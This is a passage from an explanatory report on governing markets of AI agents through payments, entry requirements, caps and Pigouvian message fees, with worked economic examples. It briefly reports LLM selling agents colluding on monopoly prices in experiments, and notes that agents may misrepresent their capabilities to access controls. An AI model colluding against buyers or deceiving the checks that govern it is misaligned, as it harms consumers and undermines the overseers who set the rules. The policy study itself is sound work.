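All the penalties so far require someone with the power to impose them. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outsider who cannot forbid actions or charge for them, but can promise to pay agents depending on what everyone does. An outcome has a "k-implementation" if such promises can bring it about at a cost of at most *k*. The theory assumes only that agents avoid dominated strategies, those for which another strategy is never worse and sometimes better.

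An invented game shows how a promised payment can change agents' choices even if nobody ever collects it. Two agents each choose A or B. The table gives one agent's payoff, and the game is the same for the other.

| | Other agent plays A | Other agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 4 | 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | 3 | 2 |

Both agents prefer the outcome where they both play A and get 4 each. But if an agent expects the other to play B, it does better by playing B too. Both playing B is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, and the agents can get stuck there with 2 each.

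If an outsider promises 3 to any agent that plays A while the other plays B, the 0 in the table becomes 3. When the other agent plays A, an agent now gets 4 for playing A and 3 for playing B. When the other plays B, it gets 3 for playing A and 2 for playing B. A is now dominant, so both agents play it, and the outsider pays nothing because neither agent plays A alone.

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove a general formula for what an outsider must pay to bring about a target outcome. The cost is the sum of the most each agent could gain by abandoning that outcome while the others stick to it. This sum is zero only if the target outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, so an outsider must pay to bring about any other outcome.

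The booking game does not meet that condition, because if both agents queue, each could gain 1 by flooding. The formula therefore gives a cost of 2 per game. A site that charges for flooding gets the same result without paying anyone. Promises are most useful when agents need help choosing between equilibria, and less useful when the good outcome is not an equilibrium.

The outsider must be able to see what the agents did, and the agents must believe that the outsider would pay. A promise that is too large also lets agents that share money profit by triggering the payment. If the outsider in the invented game promised 6 instead of 3, a principal who ran both agents could make them choose different actions and collect 9 in total, compared with 8 when both play A. The promise has to stay below 5 to prevent this. One of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples has the same weakness. It promises 10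 to one agent if both use the same fast server, which would give the pair 16 in total, compared with 10 if they used separate servers as intended.

### Steering agents that learn

An agent that learns by trial and error may never discover a promised payment that nobody collects. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies payments to such agents. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by sticking to the best single strategy throughout, given what the others did. A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many standard learning algorithms have this property.

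The method resembles the promise above. The payer compensates an agent that plays its target action when others do not play theirs, and adds a small reward for playing it. This makes the target action strictly better than the alternatives, whatever the others do, and the learners gradually settle on it.

No fixed total budget can guarantee success over an unlimited number of rounds. This is roughly because learners can keep making mistakes forever, as long as the mistakes become rarer, and each mistake may trigger another payment. But the average payment per round can fall towards zero. In games where each agent makes one choice per round, both the average payment and the remaining distance from the target shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds.

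Ignoring constants that depend on the game, payments would average 0.1 per round over 10,000 rounds, for a total of 1,000. Over 160,000 rounds, the average would halve to 0.05, but the total would rise to 8,000. The payer never needs to offer more than a fixed amount in any one round.

Steering agents with payments is harder in games with several moves if the payer sees only the moves that agents actually make. Zhang and colleagues prove that steering can then fail however high a fixed limit is set on the payment per round. If the limit can grow with the number of rounds, T, steering works, but the average payment shrinks only as T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. When the target behaviour requires agents to randomise, the payer may also have to recommend actions to them.

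*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) considers a payer that does not know the agent's preferences in advance. The payer first experiments to find out which payments change the agent's behaviour, then uses those payments to steer the agent. The average welfare loss per round shrinks towards zero if the agent explores enough and keeps its own regret low.

These guarantees do not cover the colluding sellers. A seller in Lee's market that holds the monopoly price alongside its rivals could have earned 0.14 more per period by undercutting them, if their prices had stayed the same. Its regret therefore grows in every period, so it is not a no-regret learner. It does not undercut its rivals because it expects them to react, and the definition of regret ignores such reactions. Evidence that payments and penalties work on sellers like these has to come from experiments.

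### Inconsistent agents

The theory also assumes that agents pursue payoffs consistently, but language models often do not. In Garra's market without interventions, the two prompts produced indices of 0.57 and −0.17, although costs, demand and the stated goal were the same. This difference of 0.74 exceeds the 0.49 reduction from the penalty under the high-price prompt. A principal could therefore undo much of the effect of a regulator's intervention by rewording an instruction, perhaps unintentionally.

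Cobben and colleagues found similar effects. When they added explicit numbers to the stories in two kinds of social dilemma, models chose the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, models chose the selfish equilibrium in 91% of Prisoner's Dilemma games, the type of game in the weapons example. Shuffling the order of the options also lowered success in simple coordination games by about 10 points. A model might reasonably treat a story about weapons differently from the numbers alone, because the story involves more than the numbers, but that doesn't explain the effect of shuffling the options.

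The GPT sellers in Lee's study failed at the goal in their prompt, charging more than a monopolist would and earning none of the extra profit from collusion. Lee chose small models with minimal reasoning, so larger ones may do better, but many shops would use cheap models.

A rule-maker does not need AI agents to respond to sanctions with perfect consistency. The enforced sanctions in *Institutional AI* reduced average collusion for every pair of models, though by different amounts. But the rule-maker cannot calculate the right fine from payoffs alone. It would have to test the fine on the models and prompts that firms use, and repeat the test when they change.

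Principals may also respond to changed payoffs when their agents do not. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of agent as a game. In one example, two principals choose bargaining agents, and one of them can add a tool that looks up market prices. Each does best with a cheap model, the one who can add the tool does so, and both end up with a payoff of 3.90. Expensive models without the tool would have given them 3.91 and 4.23. If a platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but their combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The prediction depends on principals comparing results and switching agents, and the agents need not understand the ban.

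Competition between principals could make agents more responsive to payoffs over time. A shop owner whose GPT seller earned little would have a reason to try another model. Without a penalty for collusion, though, the replacement might be one of the models that captured more than 70% of the extra profit from monopoly pricing.

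## Entry requirements

Because some agents respond poorly to changed payoffs, a rule-maker may also want to control which agents enter the market. The booking site could ask for proof of who is responsible for an agent, or test the agent before admitting it. It could cap the number of agents or the speed at which they work. It could also keep agents in a separate market with few links to the one people use.

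| Requirement | Harm it should prevent | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of who stands behind an agent | Damage that nobody answers for | People without accepted documents, or with good reason to stay anonymous |
| Test or trial before admission | Malfunctions that the owner did not intend | Newcomers who lack the money, time or track record to pass |
| Cap on speed or numbers | Congestion, and spending on sellers who add little | Agents that depend on speed, and latecomers |
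| Boundary around an agent economy | Crises that spread from agents to people | People and businesses that would gain by dealing with agents |

### Proof of who stands behind an agent

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that no agent should trade until the market has tied it to a legal owner. Each agent would have a permanent cryptographic identifier, such as a public key. The agent signs its messages with the matching private key. Anyone can check a signature against the public key, but only a holder of the private key can produce one.

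Signatures show that two messages came from the same agent, but not who owns it. The market therefore has to verify the legal identity of the person or company behind the agent. It records that identity in a central, tamper-proof directory, in the same entry as the agent's key, reputation and permissions.

The requirement also covers agents that other agents help create. A travel firm's agent might create one agent to search for flights and another to haggle with hotels, and both would need entries that lead back to the firm. Otherwise the firm could register one well-behaved agent and have it create unregistered ones to do the flooding. The rule is harder to apply when agents from two firms create a third together, because the new agent's entry could name either firm or both.

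Identity binding makes other rules easier to enforce. A limit of one request per agent achieves little if one owner can run a hundred agents, but a site that knows who owns each agent can apply the limit to each owner instead. Identity binding also makes it harder for an owner to escape a ban by discarding one agent and starting another.

Requiring owners to identify themselves in the directory excludes people who can't or won't do so, however well their agents behave. Some may not have documents that the directory's operator accepts. Others may want privacy, such as a tenant who wants an agent to look for a new flat without the landlord finding out. The directory could hide owners' names from other traders and reveal them only after some harm, but its operator would still know who was behind every agent.

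Some technical standards are meant to reduce this problem. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 70 standards and proposals for Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls). One of them, ERC-8126, lets agents register using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Only 2 of the 13 standards specifically for AI and agents were final, although developers already use many draft standards.

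Knowing who is responsible for an agent does not stop it from doing damage. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, describes an example in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Each broker traded under its own identifier and was legally responsible for every order that carried it. But before 2011, some brokers let customers, such as hedge funds, send orders under that identifier straight to an exchange, bypassing the broker's systems. The exchange knew which broker to hold responsible, but that broker might not know the trading was happening.

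### Tests and trials

Wikipedia has long vetted bots, which are programs that edit pages without a person deciding on each change. Its bot policy sets a high standard for them because they can edit much faster than people, receive less scrutiny per edit and may cause severe disruption if they malfunction.

To get a bot approved, its operator applies to the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled editors chosen by the community. The operator should be an experienced editor in good standing. The application states exactly what the bot will do and gives evidence that other editors want it done. A member of the group usually authorises a short trial, during which the operator reviews the bot's edits and fixes its mistakes while other editors comment. Afterwards the group can approve the task, extend the trial or decline the request.

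Approval covers a particular task, so an operator who wants the bot to do something completely new usually has to apply again. Any administrator can block an account that runs automated tasks without approval. The operator remains responsible for damage the bot causes after it is approved. One editor compares approval to a driving licence, which does not entitle the holder to speed and which the authorities can revoke.

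The approval process depends on the people who run it. *BAG, CU nominations* (2008), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, reports that a self-nominated member of the group quickly approved a bot that broke the policy. Wikipedia then moved nominations for the group to a more prominent page so that more editors would take part. It is hard to say how much damage the process prevents, because nobody has run a comparable Wikipedia without it.

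A trial also gives little evidence of how an agent will behave after it changes. An AI agent's behaviour may shift when its supplier updates the underlying model, even if its owner changes nothing. A rule-maker can repeat the trial or check each action the agent takes.

The SEC chose to check each action because it was concerned about how quickly a faulty program could do damage. In the SEC's example, a program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices a fault for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

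The market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers to run automatic checks on every order before it reaches an exchange. The checks must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that look like mistakes, for example because the price is far from the current one. With limited exceptions, the broker must control the checks itself. It must also review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. *Market access*, published by FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, states that the rule effectively prohibits "naked" access, in which orders reach an exchange unchecked.

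*Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* examines what happened after the final part of the rule took effect in November 2011. The checks delayed orders slightly, and some traders whose strategies depended on speed left the market. Their departure helped the firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares at posted prices. These firms lose money when news breaks and a faster trader accepts their old price before they can change it. They had fewer of these losses, which made trading easier and cheaper for others.

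This is good evidence that an entry requirement can improve a market even if it drives some participants out, but not that the checks prevented faulty orders, which was the SEC's reason for introducing them. A rule that only slowed customers' orders might have had a similar effect.

Knight Capital, a large US broker, had its worst failure when the market access rule was already in force. A summary by the Australian university UNSW, *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, traces the failure to a known coding defect that stopped the firm's software from detecting when it had filled an order. In the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012, the software sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. According to Courthouse News, Knight lost over $460 million on shares it bought and sold by mistake.

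The SEC (2013) found that Knight had lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed its controls. The firm agreed to pay $12 million, in the first enforcement action under the rule. That is less than 3% of what the failure had already cost it, so a larger fine might not have made Knight much more careful. The rule's weakness was that it left the firm to design and review its own checks.

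Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to meet minimum standards before they enter a market, such as withstanding manipulation and letting authorised overseers stop them safely. Agents would receive certificates and be tested again as testing methods improved. Each agent would also register for particular roles, such as "data analyst", and the market would give it access only to the tools and data those roles require.

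Safety checks can make an agent slower and more expensive to run, so careful developers may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that developers will be able to charge more for certified agents, but that will happen only if customers value the certificate. If a market admits only certified agents, every developer has to meet the same standard, and none can undercut the others by skipping it. But this also keeps out some cheap agents that would never have caused trouble.

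### A boundary around an agent economy

Identity checks and tests apply to one agent at a time. But a group of agents can cause a crisis even if each has a known owner and has passed its test, as automated traders may have done in the 2010 Flash Crash. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers a boundary around a whole "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents deal with one another.

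Tomašev and colleagues define a sandbox's permeability as how much events inside it can affect the outside, and vice versa. In practice, this largely depends on how freely the agent economy trades with the human one. In a fully permeable sandbox, agents take part in the existing economy, and they expect something close to this to emerge by default. In an impermeable sandbox, agents trade only with each other, which might suit experiments or early tests of agents intended for high-risk industries.

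In one example, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. One could let the other book it in return for payment in a special currency for agents, then later spend that currency on something its own user cares about more. Keeping this currency separate from ordinary money would give ordinary money some protection if the agent currency collapsed.

But the accommodation is real, and its owner will want ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues accept that, for this reason, a completely sealed agent economy would be useless. The links that make an agent economy valuable are also the routes by which it can do harm, which *Distributional AGI Safety* calls the "leakage problem". One safeguard is to have a person approve any action that affects the outside world, but agents could produce more requests than people can check.

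The rules for moving money across the boundary affect who bears the losses. Suppose a site lets each user convert up to $200 a month into agent currency. If the currency collapses in the third month, a user loses at most $600 of their own money. A limit on converting the currency back would offer less protection, because it would slow a panic but trap users' money inside.

Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* divides the boundary into six "gates" that rule-makers could open or close separately. They cover legal status, finance, digital services, the physical world, scarce resources such as energy and computing power, and the labour market. Access can depend on what an agent can do. For example, an agent that can create other agents might be free to make ordinary payments but need a verified human's approval to borrow money or buy shares.

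Donnat uses a trading agent to show why rule-makers can't consider each gate alone. At first the agent trades only shares, within limits its owner sets. To keep up with competitors, the owner removes the limits and lets it trade derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. The risk remains manageable because people still have to sign those contracts. Separately, regulators allow automated systems to make binding financial commitments, and derivatives markets start accepting orders directly from agents. The agent can then take on large obligations faster than anyone can supervise it, although neither the owner nor the regulators intended this.

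The proposal relies on gates being able to verify what an agent can do. Donnat acknowledges that agents may misrepresent themselves and that enforcement is unsolved.

Limiting AI agents' access to a market also requires cooperation, because how open the market is depends on many separate decisions. Two booking sites might both prefer a market with limited access for agents, but each could gain customers by opening up while the other stayed closed. A regulator that covers both sites can set a common limit, whereas a site that restricts access alone may just lose customers.

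### Caps on speed

A speed cap protects the resources that agents use up, which on Wikipedia include server capacity and the attention of the editors who review changes. Wikipedia bots normally make no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval, and those on trial should work slowly enough for people to review their edits. Urgent work, such as undoing vandalism, can go faster. Operators can also set their bots to slow down automatically when the servers are busy.

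A limit on requests per owner would stop agents from flooding the booking site and, unlike a charge, wouldn't rely on them to weigh up the cost. The site would reject extra requests even if the agents ignored the rule. But a fixed limit treats every request alike, so an agent trying to rebook a stranded family has no more access than one checking prices for next summer.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest limits that tighten at signs of danger, such as a sudden rise in dealings between agents or in the rate at which one agent creates others. The market could slow those agents, isolate them or, in an emergency, pause all non-essential activity. Such limits interfere less with ordinary trading than a permanent cap would, though someone has to decide what counts as a warning sign.

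### Caps on numbers

*Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) shows that free entry can attract too many firms when each has to pay a fixed cost to set up and prices stay above the cost of production, although economists usually presume that free entry benefits society.

The following case uses their formulas. Firms sell identical products, and buyers will purchase a total quantity *Q* at a price of 1 − *Q*. Production costs nothing, but each firm pays 1/64 to enter. Each firm then chooses how much to sell, taking the others' quantities as given.

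If the other firms sell *R* in total, a firm that sells *q* earns *q*(1 − *R* − *q*), which is highest when *q* = (1 − *R*)/2. When *N* firms all follow this rule, each sells 1/(*N* + 1). The price is also 1/(*N* + 1), so each firm earns 1/(*N* + 1)² before its entry cost. Firms keep entering until these earnings fall to 1/64, which happens with seven firms.

Total surplus is highest with only three, because the general condition for the best number, *N*, becomes (*N* + 1)³ = 64 in this case.

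| | Price | Consumer surplus | Profit after entry costs | Charge collected | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free entry, seven firms | 0.125 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Three firms, free licences | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Three firms, entry charge of 3/64 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.42 |

The reason is that a new firm takes much of its business from the others. When a fourth firm enters, it sells 0.20, but the first three each cut their sales from 0.25 to 0.20, so total sales rise by only 0.05. Buyers value those extra goods at about 0.011, which is less than the 0.016 the firm spends to enter. The firm enters anyway because it earns 0.04 and, like an agent that floods the booking site, ignores the harm to others.

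An entry charge of 3/64 would hold the number of firms at three. It raises the total cost of entry to 1/16, exactly what each of three firms earns from sales. A fourth firm would earn only 1/25, so it would stay out.

Whether limiting entry is an improvement depends on the aim. It raises total surplus by 0.04 but doubles the price and cuts consumer surplus from 0.38 to 0.28. A rule-maker who cares only about buyers should therefore prefer free entry, unless it can give them the revenue from the charge. The three firms would pay 0.14 in total, and if buyers received all of it, their surplus would rise to 0.42, more than under free entry. If the rule-maker gave away three licences instead, the firms would keep the 0.14.

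The result also depends on several features of the market:

- **Variety:** When sellers offer different things, a new one may give buyers a choice they value but don't fully pay for. Mankiw and Whinston show that free entry can then attract too few firms.
- **Whole numbers:** Even when products are identical, free entry can leave a market one firm short of the best number. In one of their examples, the loss approaches a quarter of the surplus available.
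- **Collusion:** If every entrant joins a cartel, the price stays at the monopoly level and each extra firm only adds another entry cost. If an entrant breaks the cartel, as the extra seller did in Garra's pricing experiment, keeping it out harms buyers.
- **Differences between firms:** Galera, Rodríguez-Tejedo and Molero (2011) note that the standard proofs assume identical firms. In a real market, the fourth firm might have lower costs than the first three.

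For AI agents, the size of the entry cost may matter most. If entry cost one millionth instead of 1/64, 999 firms would enter, when 99 would be best. But the loss from having too many would be only 0.17% of the maximum possible surplus, compared with 7.8% when entry costs 1/64. Starting another copy of a selling agent is cheap, so this argument gives little reason to limit the number of AI sellers. It gives more reason where each seller also needs its own warehouse, staff or advertising. A rule-maker worried about congestion would do better to limit the number of requests than the number of sellers.

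Setting the right charge also requires information that a rule-maker may not have. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* uses data on advertising prices, listening and the number of stations in 135 US metropolitan markets to estimate the cost of excess entry. The paper had to infer the stations' costs by assuming that new stations would keep opening as long as it was profitable. A marketplace that misjudged sellers' costs could easily set a charge that kept out firms it needed.

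### The objection that entry rules protect incumbents

Existing firms may support an entry rule because it keeps competitors out. In the worked example, three firms given licences at no charge would make a combined profit of 0.14, compared with zero under free entry, so they would favour the cap even if it didn't help buyers. A platform that sells its own agent has a similar reason to set a test that rivals' agents will fail.

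The objection is strongest against caps on the number of firms, since these work by keeping out firms that want to enter. An entry charge or an auction of licences can at least take the profits away from incumbents. Incumbents should have to pay the charge too, or it gives them another advantage.

A test can be open to everyone and still favour some firms. The SEC's rule applied to brokers' own trades as well as their customers'. But Markets Media's *Market access rule debated* reports that, soon after the rule was adopted, Adam Afshar, who ran a trading firm that used AI, warned of a "two-tier market" in which brokers traded faster than their customers. The later finding that trading conditions improved partly addresses this concern, because other investors gained when some fast traders left. It does not show that brokers and customers shared the burden fairly.

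Expensive tests can also favour large companies. A $50,000 safety test would be a minor expense for a large platform but could stop a two-person company from entering. Matching the requirements to the harm an agent could do can reduce this advantage. Wikipedia lets bot operators experiment on their own pages without approval, and can approve simple, uncontroversial tasks without a trial. A booking site could similarly let a new developer's agent make a few reservations a day after only an identity check, and require the full test before it made thousands.

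## Fees and taxes

An agent that has passed every entry check can still send too many messages, bids or applications. The charge on flooding in the booking game dealt with this, but its size came from an invented payoff table. In a real market, the rule-maker has to work out how much to charge. Economists' usual answer is a corrective fee, or Pigouvian tax (after Arthur Pigou), equal to the harm each action does to other people.

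### The price of six seconds

Suppose an agent sends people unsolicited offers at a cost of $0.002 each. Reading one takes six seconds, and the reader's time is worth $30 an hour, so each offer costs the reader $0.05. The agent's principal doesn't bear that cost, so the principal gains from sending any offer that is worth more than $0.002 to them.

If one reader in a thousand buys, and each sale brings in $5, a message is worth $0.005 to the principal. At a sending cost of $0.002 each, a million messages earn the principal $3,000 and take up $50,000 worth of readers' time. With a fee of $0.05 per message, a message has to be worth more than $0.052 to the principal, which is the sending cost plus the value of the reader's time. The principal would stop sending unless it could find a group in which at least one reader in 96 buys. The fee leaves that search to the principal, who knows more about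 the offer than the rule-maker does.

Readers also benefit from some messages. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, show that the best fee is then the cost of reading minus the reader's average benefit. They assume that a message's value to the sender is independent of its value to the reader. If the average message is worth $0.03 to the reader, the fee should fall from $0.05 to $0.02. If it is worth more than $0.05, the best fee is negative, and readers should pay senders to write more.

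### Who receives the fee

The next example applies their formulas to one reader and 1,000 possible messages. After sending costs, the messages are worth between zero and $0.10 to their senders, with values spread evenly across that range. Reading each message costs the reader $0.05 and brings no benefit.

| | Messages sent | Senders' gain | Reader's gain | Platform's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
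| No fee | 1,000 | $50.00 | −$50.00 | $0 | $0 |
| $0.05, kept by the platform | 500 | $12.50 | −$25.00 | $25.00 | $12.50 |
| $0.05, paid to the reader | 500 | $12.50 | $0 | $0 | $12.50 |
| $0.075, set by and paid to the reader | 250 | $3.13 | $6.25 | $0 | $9.38 |

A $0.05 fee produces the same total gain whoever receives it, but the reader breaks even only if the fee goes to them. A reader who can also choose the fee sets it at $0.075, like a monopolist selling attention. The higher fee deters 250 messages that were worth more than they cost.

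A perfect spam filter would do worse here than any of the fees. It would block all 1,000 messages, including those worth $0.10 to their senders, because the reader wants none of them. If the reader wanted some of the messages, the filter might do better than a flat fee, which is the same for wanted and unwanted messages.

In 2006, AOL and Yahoo planned to charge bulk senders for direct access to inboxes. Marshall Van Alstyne, one of Loder's co-authors, said in BU Today's *How to Kill Spam Dead in Its Tracks* that he expected the fees to reduce fraudulent email but increase advertising from companies that could afford them. Under his own plan, recipients would have received a few cents for each unwanted message.

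If readers are paid, someone could open thousands of accounts just to collect fees. The blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* objected that a system like Van Alstyne's would cost billions to build and become a constant source of fraud.

### When effort no longer limits requests

AI agents make such fees more urgent because they remove the effort that used to limit requests. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When AI can write a tailored cover letter with almost no effort from the applicant, each applicant has a reason to apply for more jobs. Employers then spend longer screening applications and find it harder to pick the right person. They also learn less from a tailored letter, which used to be evidence that the applicant wanted that particular job.

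*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay by Imas and Krishnan published in Strange Loop Canon, simulates a marketplace in which customers' agents contact contractors. When every customer has an agent, contractors receive five times as many requests, the response rate falls from 48% to 2%, and net welfare drops by 88%. The total number of replies also falls, because contractors who once answered 48 of 100 requests now answer about 10 of 500.

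Introducing prices recovered most of the lost welfare. However, the simulation added money and an exchange, so customers and contractors no longer all had to message one another. It therefore tested a new way of trading more than a fee on messages. It also had no real customers, and the 88% figure depends on how its designers modelled the contractors' limited capacity.

Congestion can harm AI agents that read messages. An agent has no wage, but each message it reads uses computing power and space in its limited working memory. In *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that each organised up to 20 meetings at once. When an agent's memory was full and it discarded the oldest replies first, 97% of its proposals repeated times that someone had already rejected. A fee based on six seconds of human attention would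 be wrong for such an agent, because its main loss may be the older message that a new one displaces.

Limits on applications are the main alternative to fees. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a paper on AI in freight markets, cites 2021 research which found that too many applications can destroy the gains from a matching platform, and that limiting or redirecting applications restores them. The paper also cites a simulated marketplace in which well-meant interventions made trading worse, so rule-makers should test a fee or a limit before relying on it.

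### Postage for email

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed a fee for email in the form of computing time. They wanted to deter bulk senders without making a note between friends cost as much as a stamp.

Before sending a message, the sender's computer would solve a puzzle based on the message, the recipient and the time. The recipient's computer would check the answer and, if it was wrong, discard the message. Solving a puzzle might take ten seconds and checking the answer a hundredth of a second. One proposed puzzle is to find a square root in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. Finding the root takes many multiplications, while checking it takes one.

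Solving a thousand puzzles also had to take about a thousand times as long as solving one. People could exempt their regular correspondents from the puzzles. Senders of legitimate bulk mail could pay a trusted authority to solve the puzzles using a secret shortcut, and the authority could pass that money on to recipients.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. About 43 seconds per message might have been enough for spammers who paid for their own machines, but many spammers hijacked other people's computers. If they controlled a million machines, cutting spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email would have required a 346-second puzzle. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so it would have spent nearly six hours a day on puzzles. Many people sent far more, and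 records from a large British internet provider indicated that a significant number of them would have had to cut back. CircleID reports that Cynthia Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable.

Fees paid in money avoid the problem of stolen computing time. Loder and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment with paid email stamps, in which senders wrote fewer messages and chose recipients more carefully. Charging for each message reduced email more than a flat charge for access did, as expected from the booking game. But recipients did not treat postage as a sign that a message was worth reading.

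If every message carries a fixed fee, a long-lost friend pays as much as a spammer. Loder and colleagues therefore propose an "attention bond", a refundable deposit that a first-time sender pays and the recipient can keep after reading the message. Senders who expect their messages to be welcome also expect to get the deposit back, so the bond mainly deters those who know their messages are unwanted.

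### Trading messages

Stock exchanges had automated traders long before AI agents, and most of the messages they send are offers to trade and cancellations of earlier offers. In April 2012, Canada's market regulator, IIROC, began to charge traders in proportion to the number of messages they sent. The regulator said the new fees better reflected what drove its costs (Flanagan, 2012, *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate*).

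Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, found that the number of trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30% after the introduction of a small charge per message. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) estimates that high-frequency traders, who use fast programs to send very large numbers of orders, cut their daily messages by about 20%. Both results suggest that automated traders respond to such a charge.

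But trading also became more expensive. Malinova and colleagues found that the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, rose by 9%. Institutions paid more to trade immediately at the posted price, while small investors' costs for such trades did not change.

The formula for unsolicited messages helps explain this. Some messages come from firms that post prices for others to trade at and update them when news arrives. Monitoring these messages costs the regulator money, but the messages also benefit other traders. The Canadian fee recovered the monitoring cost without deducting the benefit. It also divided the regulator's bill by the number of messages, so the fee per message rose when traders sent fewer. If a regulator needs $1,000 and traders send 100,000 messages, each message costs a cent, but if they send half as many, each costs two cents. A corrective fee would rise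 only if each message did more harm.

In 2013, Italy began taxing orders that traders changed or cancelled within half a second. The tax was 0.02% of the order's value and applied once such orders exceeded a set share of a trader's activity. Cancelling a €10,000 order could therefore cost €2, and cancelling a €100,000 order €20, although both put much the same load on an exchange's computers. Traders could avoid the tax by waiting slightly longer than half a second.

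### Posts, papers and page visits

Shahidi and colleagues expect social networks to charge for posts, and online shops to add charges or limits that discourage fake listings. Academic conferences face similar pressure, because AI can draft a paper much faster than a reviewer can assess it. IJCAI, a large AI conference, introduced a $100 submission fee for 2026 but waived it for papers whose authors had submitted nothing else.

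If three reviewers each spend four hours on a paper and their time is worth $30 an hour, the review takes $360 worth of their time. A $100 submission fee may still be high enough, because good papers benefit people other than their authors, and the fee should be lower to reflect that benefit. But a flat fee charges authors as much for a careful paper as for a careless one, and an author whose career depends on publishing may be willing to pay $100 for another attempt.

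Websites have begun to charge automated visitors too. In 2025, Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for many websites, introduced "pay-per-crawl", which lets site owners charge agents for access. Shahidi and colleagues call its logic Pigouvian, because agents would pay for the traffic they create. But the owner sets the price, and has the same reason to overcharge as the reader in the earlier example. A site with unique information could charge far more than a visit costs it.

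Such charges need a cheap way to collect very small sums. One is x402, named after the web status code reserved for "payment required". When an agent requests something from a website, the site responds with a price. Without needing a person's approval, the agent repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation, and an intermediary records the payment on a blockchain, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar.

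Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, counted 66.1 million x402 payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The median payment was one cent and the total was $6.1 million, about $39,000 a day. The researchers worked at Circle, which issues the main currency used for these payments, so they had an interest in the system's success. They acknowledge that providers can pay themselves to look popular, so some of the payments may not be real purchases.

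A five-cent message fee would therefore be practical today, but a fee of a small fraction of a cent might not be, because processing a payment can cost about as much as the payment itself. Most x402 payments appear to be ordinary purchases of services, so their volume is weak evidence of whether agents do less harm to others.

### Fees and poorer users

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) considers how unequal access to AI agents could widen existing gaps in power and opportunity, and how broad enough access could narrow them. Fees on what agents do could add to the inequality. When applying for jobs took effort, people were limited by their time, and everyone had the same 24 hours in a day, though some had more of them free. With a fee of $1 per application, the limit would depend on money instead. A hundred applications would cost $100, which a well-paid lawyer would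 barely notice but an unemployed cleaner might not have.

The fee may therefore block the cleaner's application even if the cleaner needs the job more. This objection also applies to computational postage. Laurie and Clayton note that a puzzle taking ten seconds on a fast computer of the time could take an hour or more on a handheld one.

One remedy is to share the revenue equally among users. Suppose a platform has 100 users and charges $0.05 a message. Ninety users send 10 messages each a month, and the other ten send 1,000 each. The platform collects $545 and returns $5.45 to each user.

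| | Fees paid | Share of revenue | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | $0.50 | $5.45 | gains $4.95 |
| Heavy user | $50.00 | $5.45 | loses $44.55 |

The equal shares barely weaken the incentive, since sending another message costs $0.05 and raises the sender's own share by only $0.0005. But they help poorer people only if poorer people send fewer messages than others, and an unemployed person may apply for more jobs than anyone else. A free allowance, such as 20 applications a month, would help that person more directly. Both remedies need identity checks, because without them heavy users will open new accounts to collect extra shares and allowances.

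### Fees or quotas

A rule-maker can also cap the number of messages. If it knew what each message was worth to its sender, a cap and a fee could give the same result. In the example with 1,000 possible messages, a cap of 500 that let through the most valuable ones would match a fee of $0.05. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman asked which method does better when the rule-maker is uncertain.

If messages turn out to be worth twice as much to senders as expected, their values are spread evenly between zero and $0.20. Reading each message still costs $0.05, so 750 are worth sending. The $0.05 fee lets through exactly those 750. The cap still allows only 500, blocking 250 messages whose combined value exceeds their reading cost by $6.25.

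Now suppose a server handles 500 requests without trouble but fails at 501. The cap keeps it running whatever the requests are worth, but the fee lets 750 through, and the server fails.

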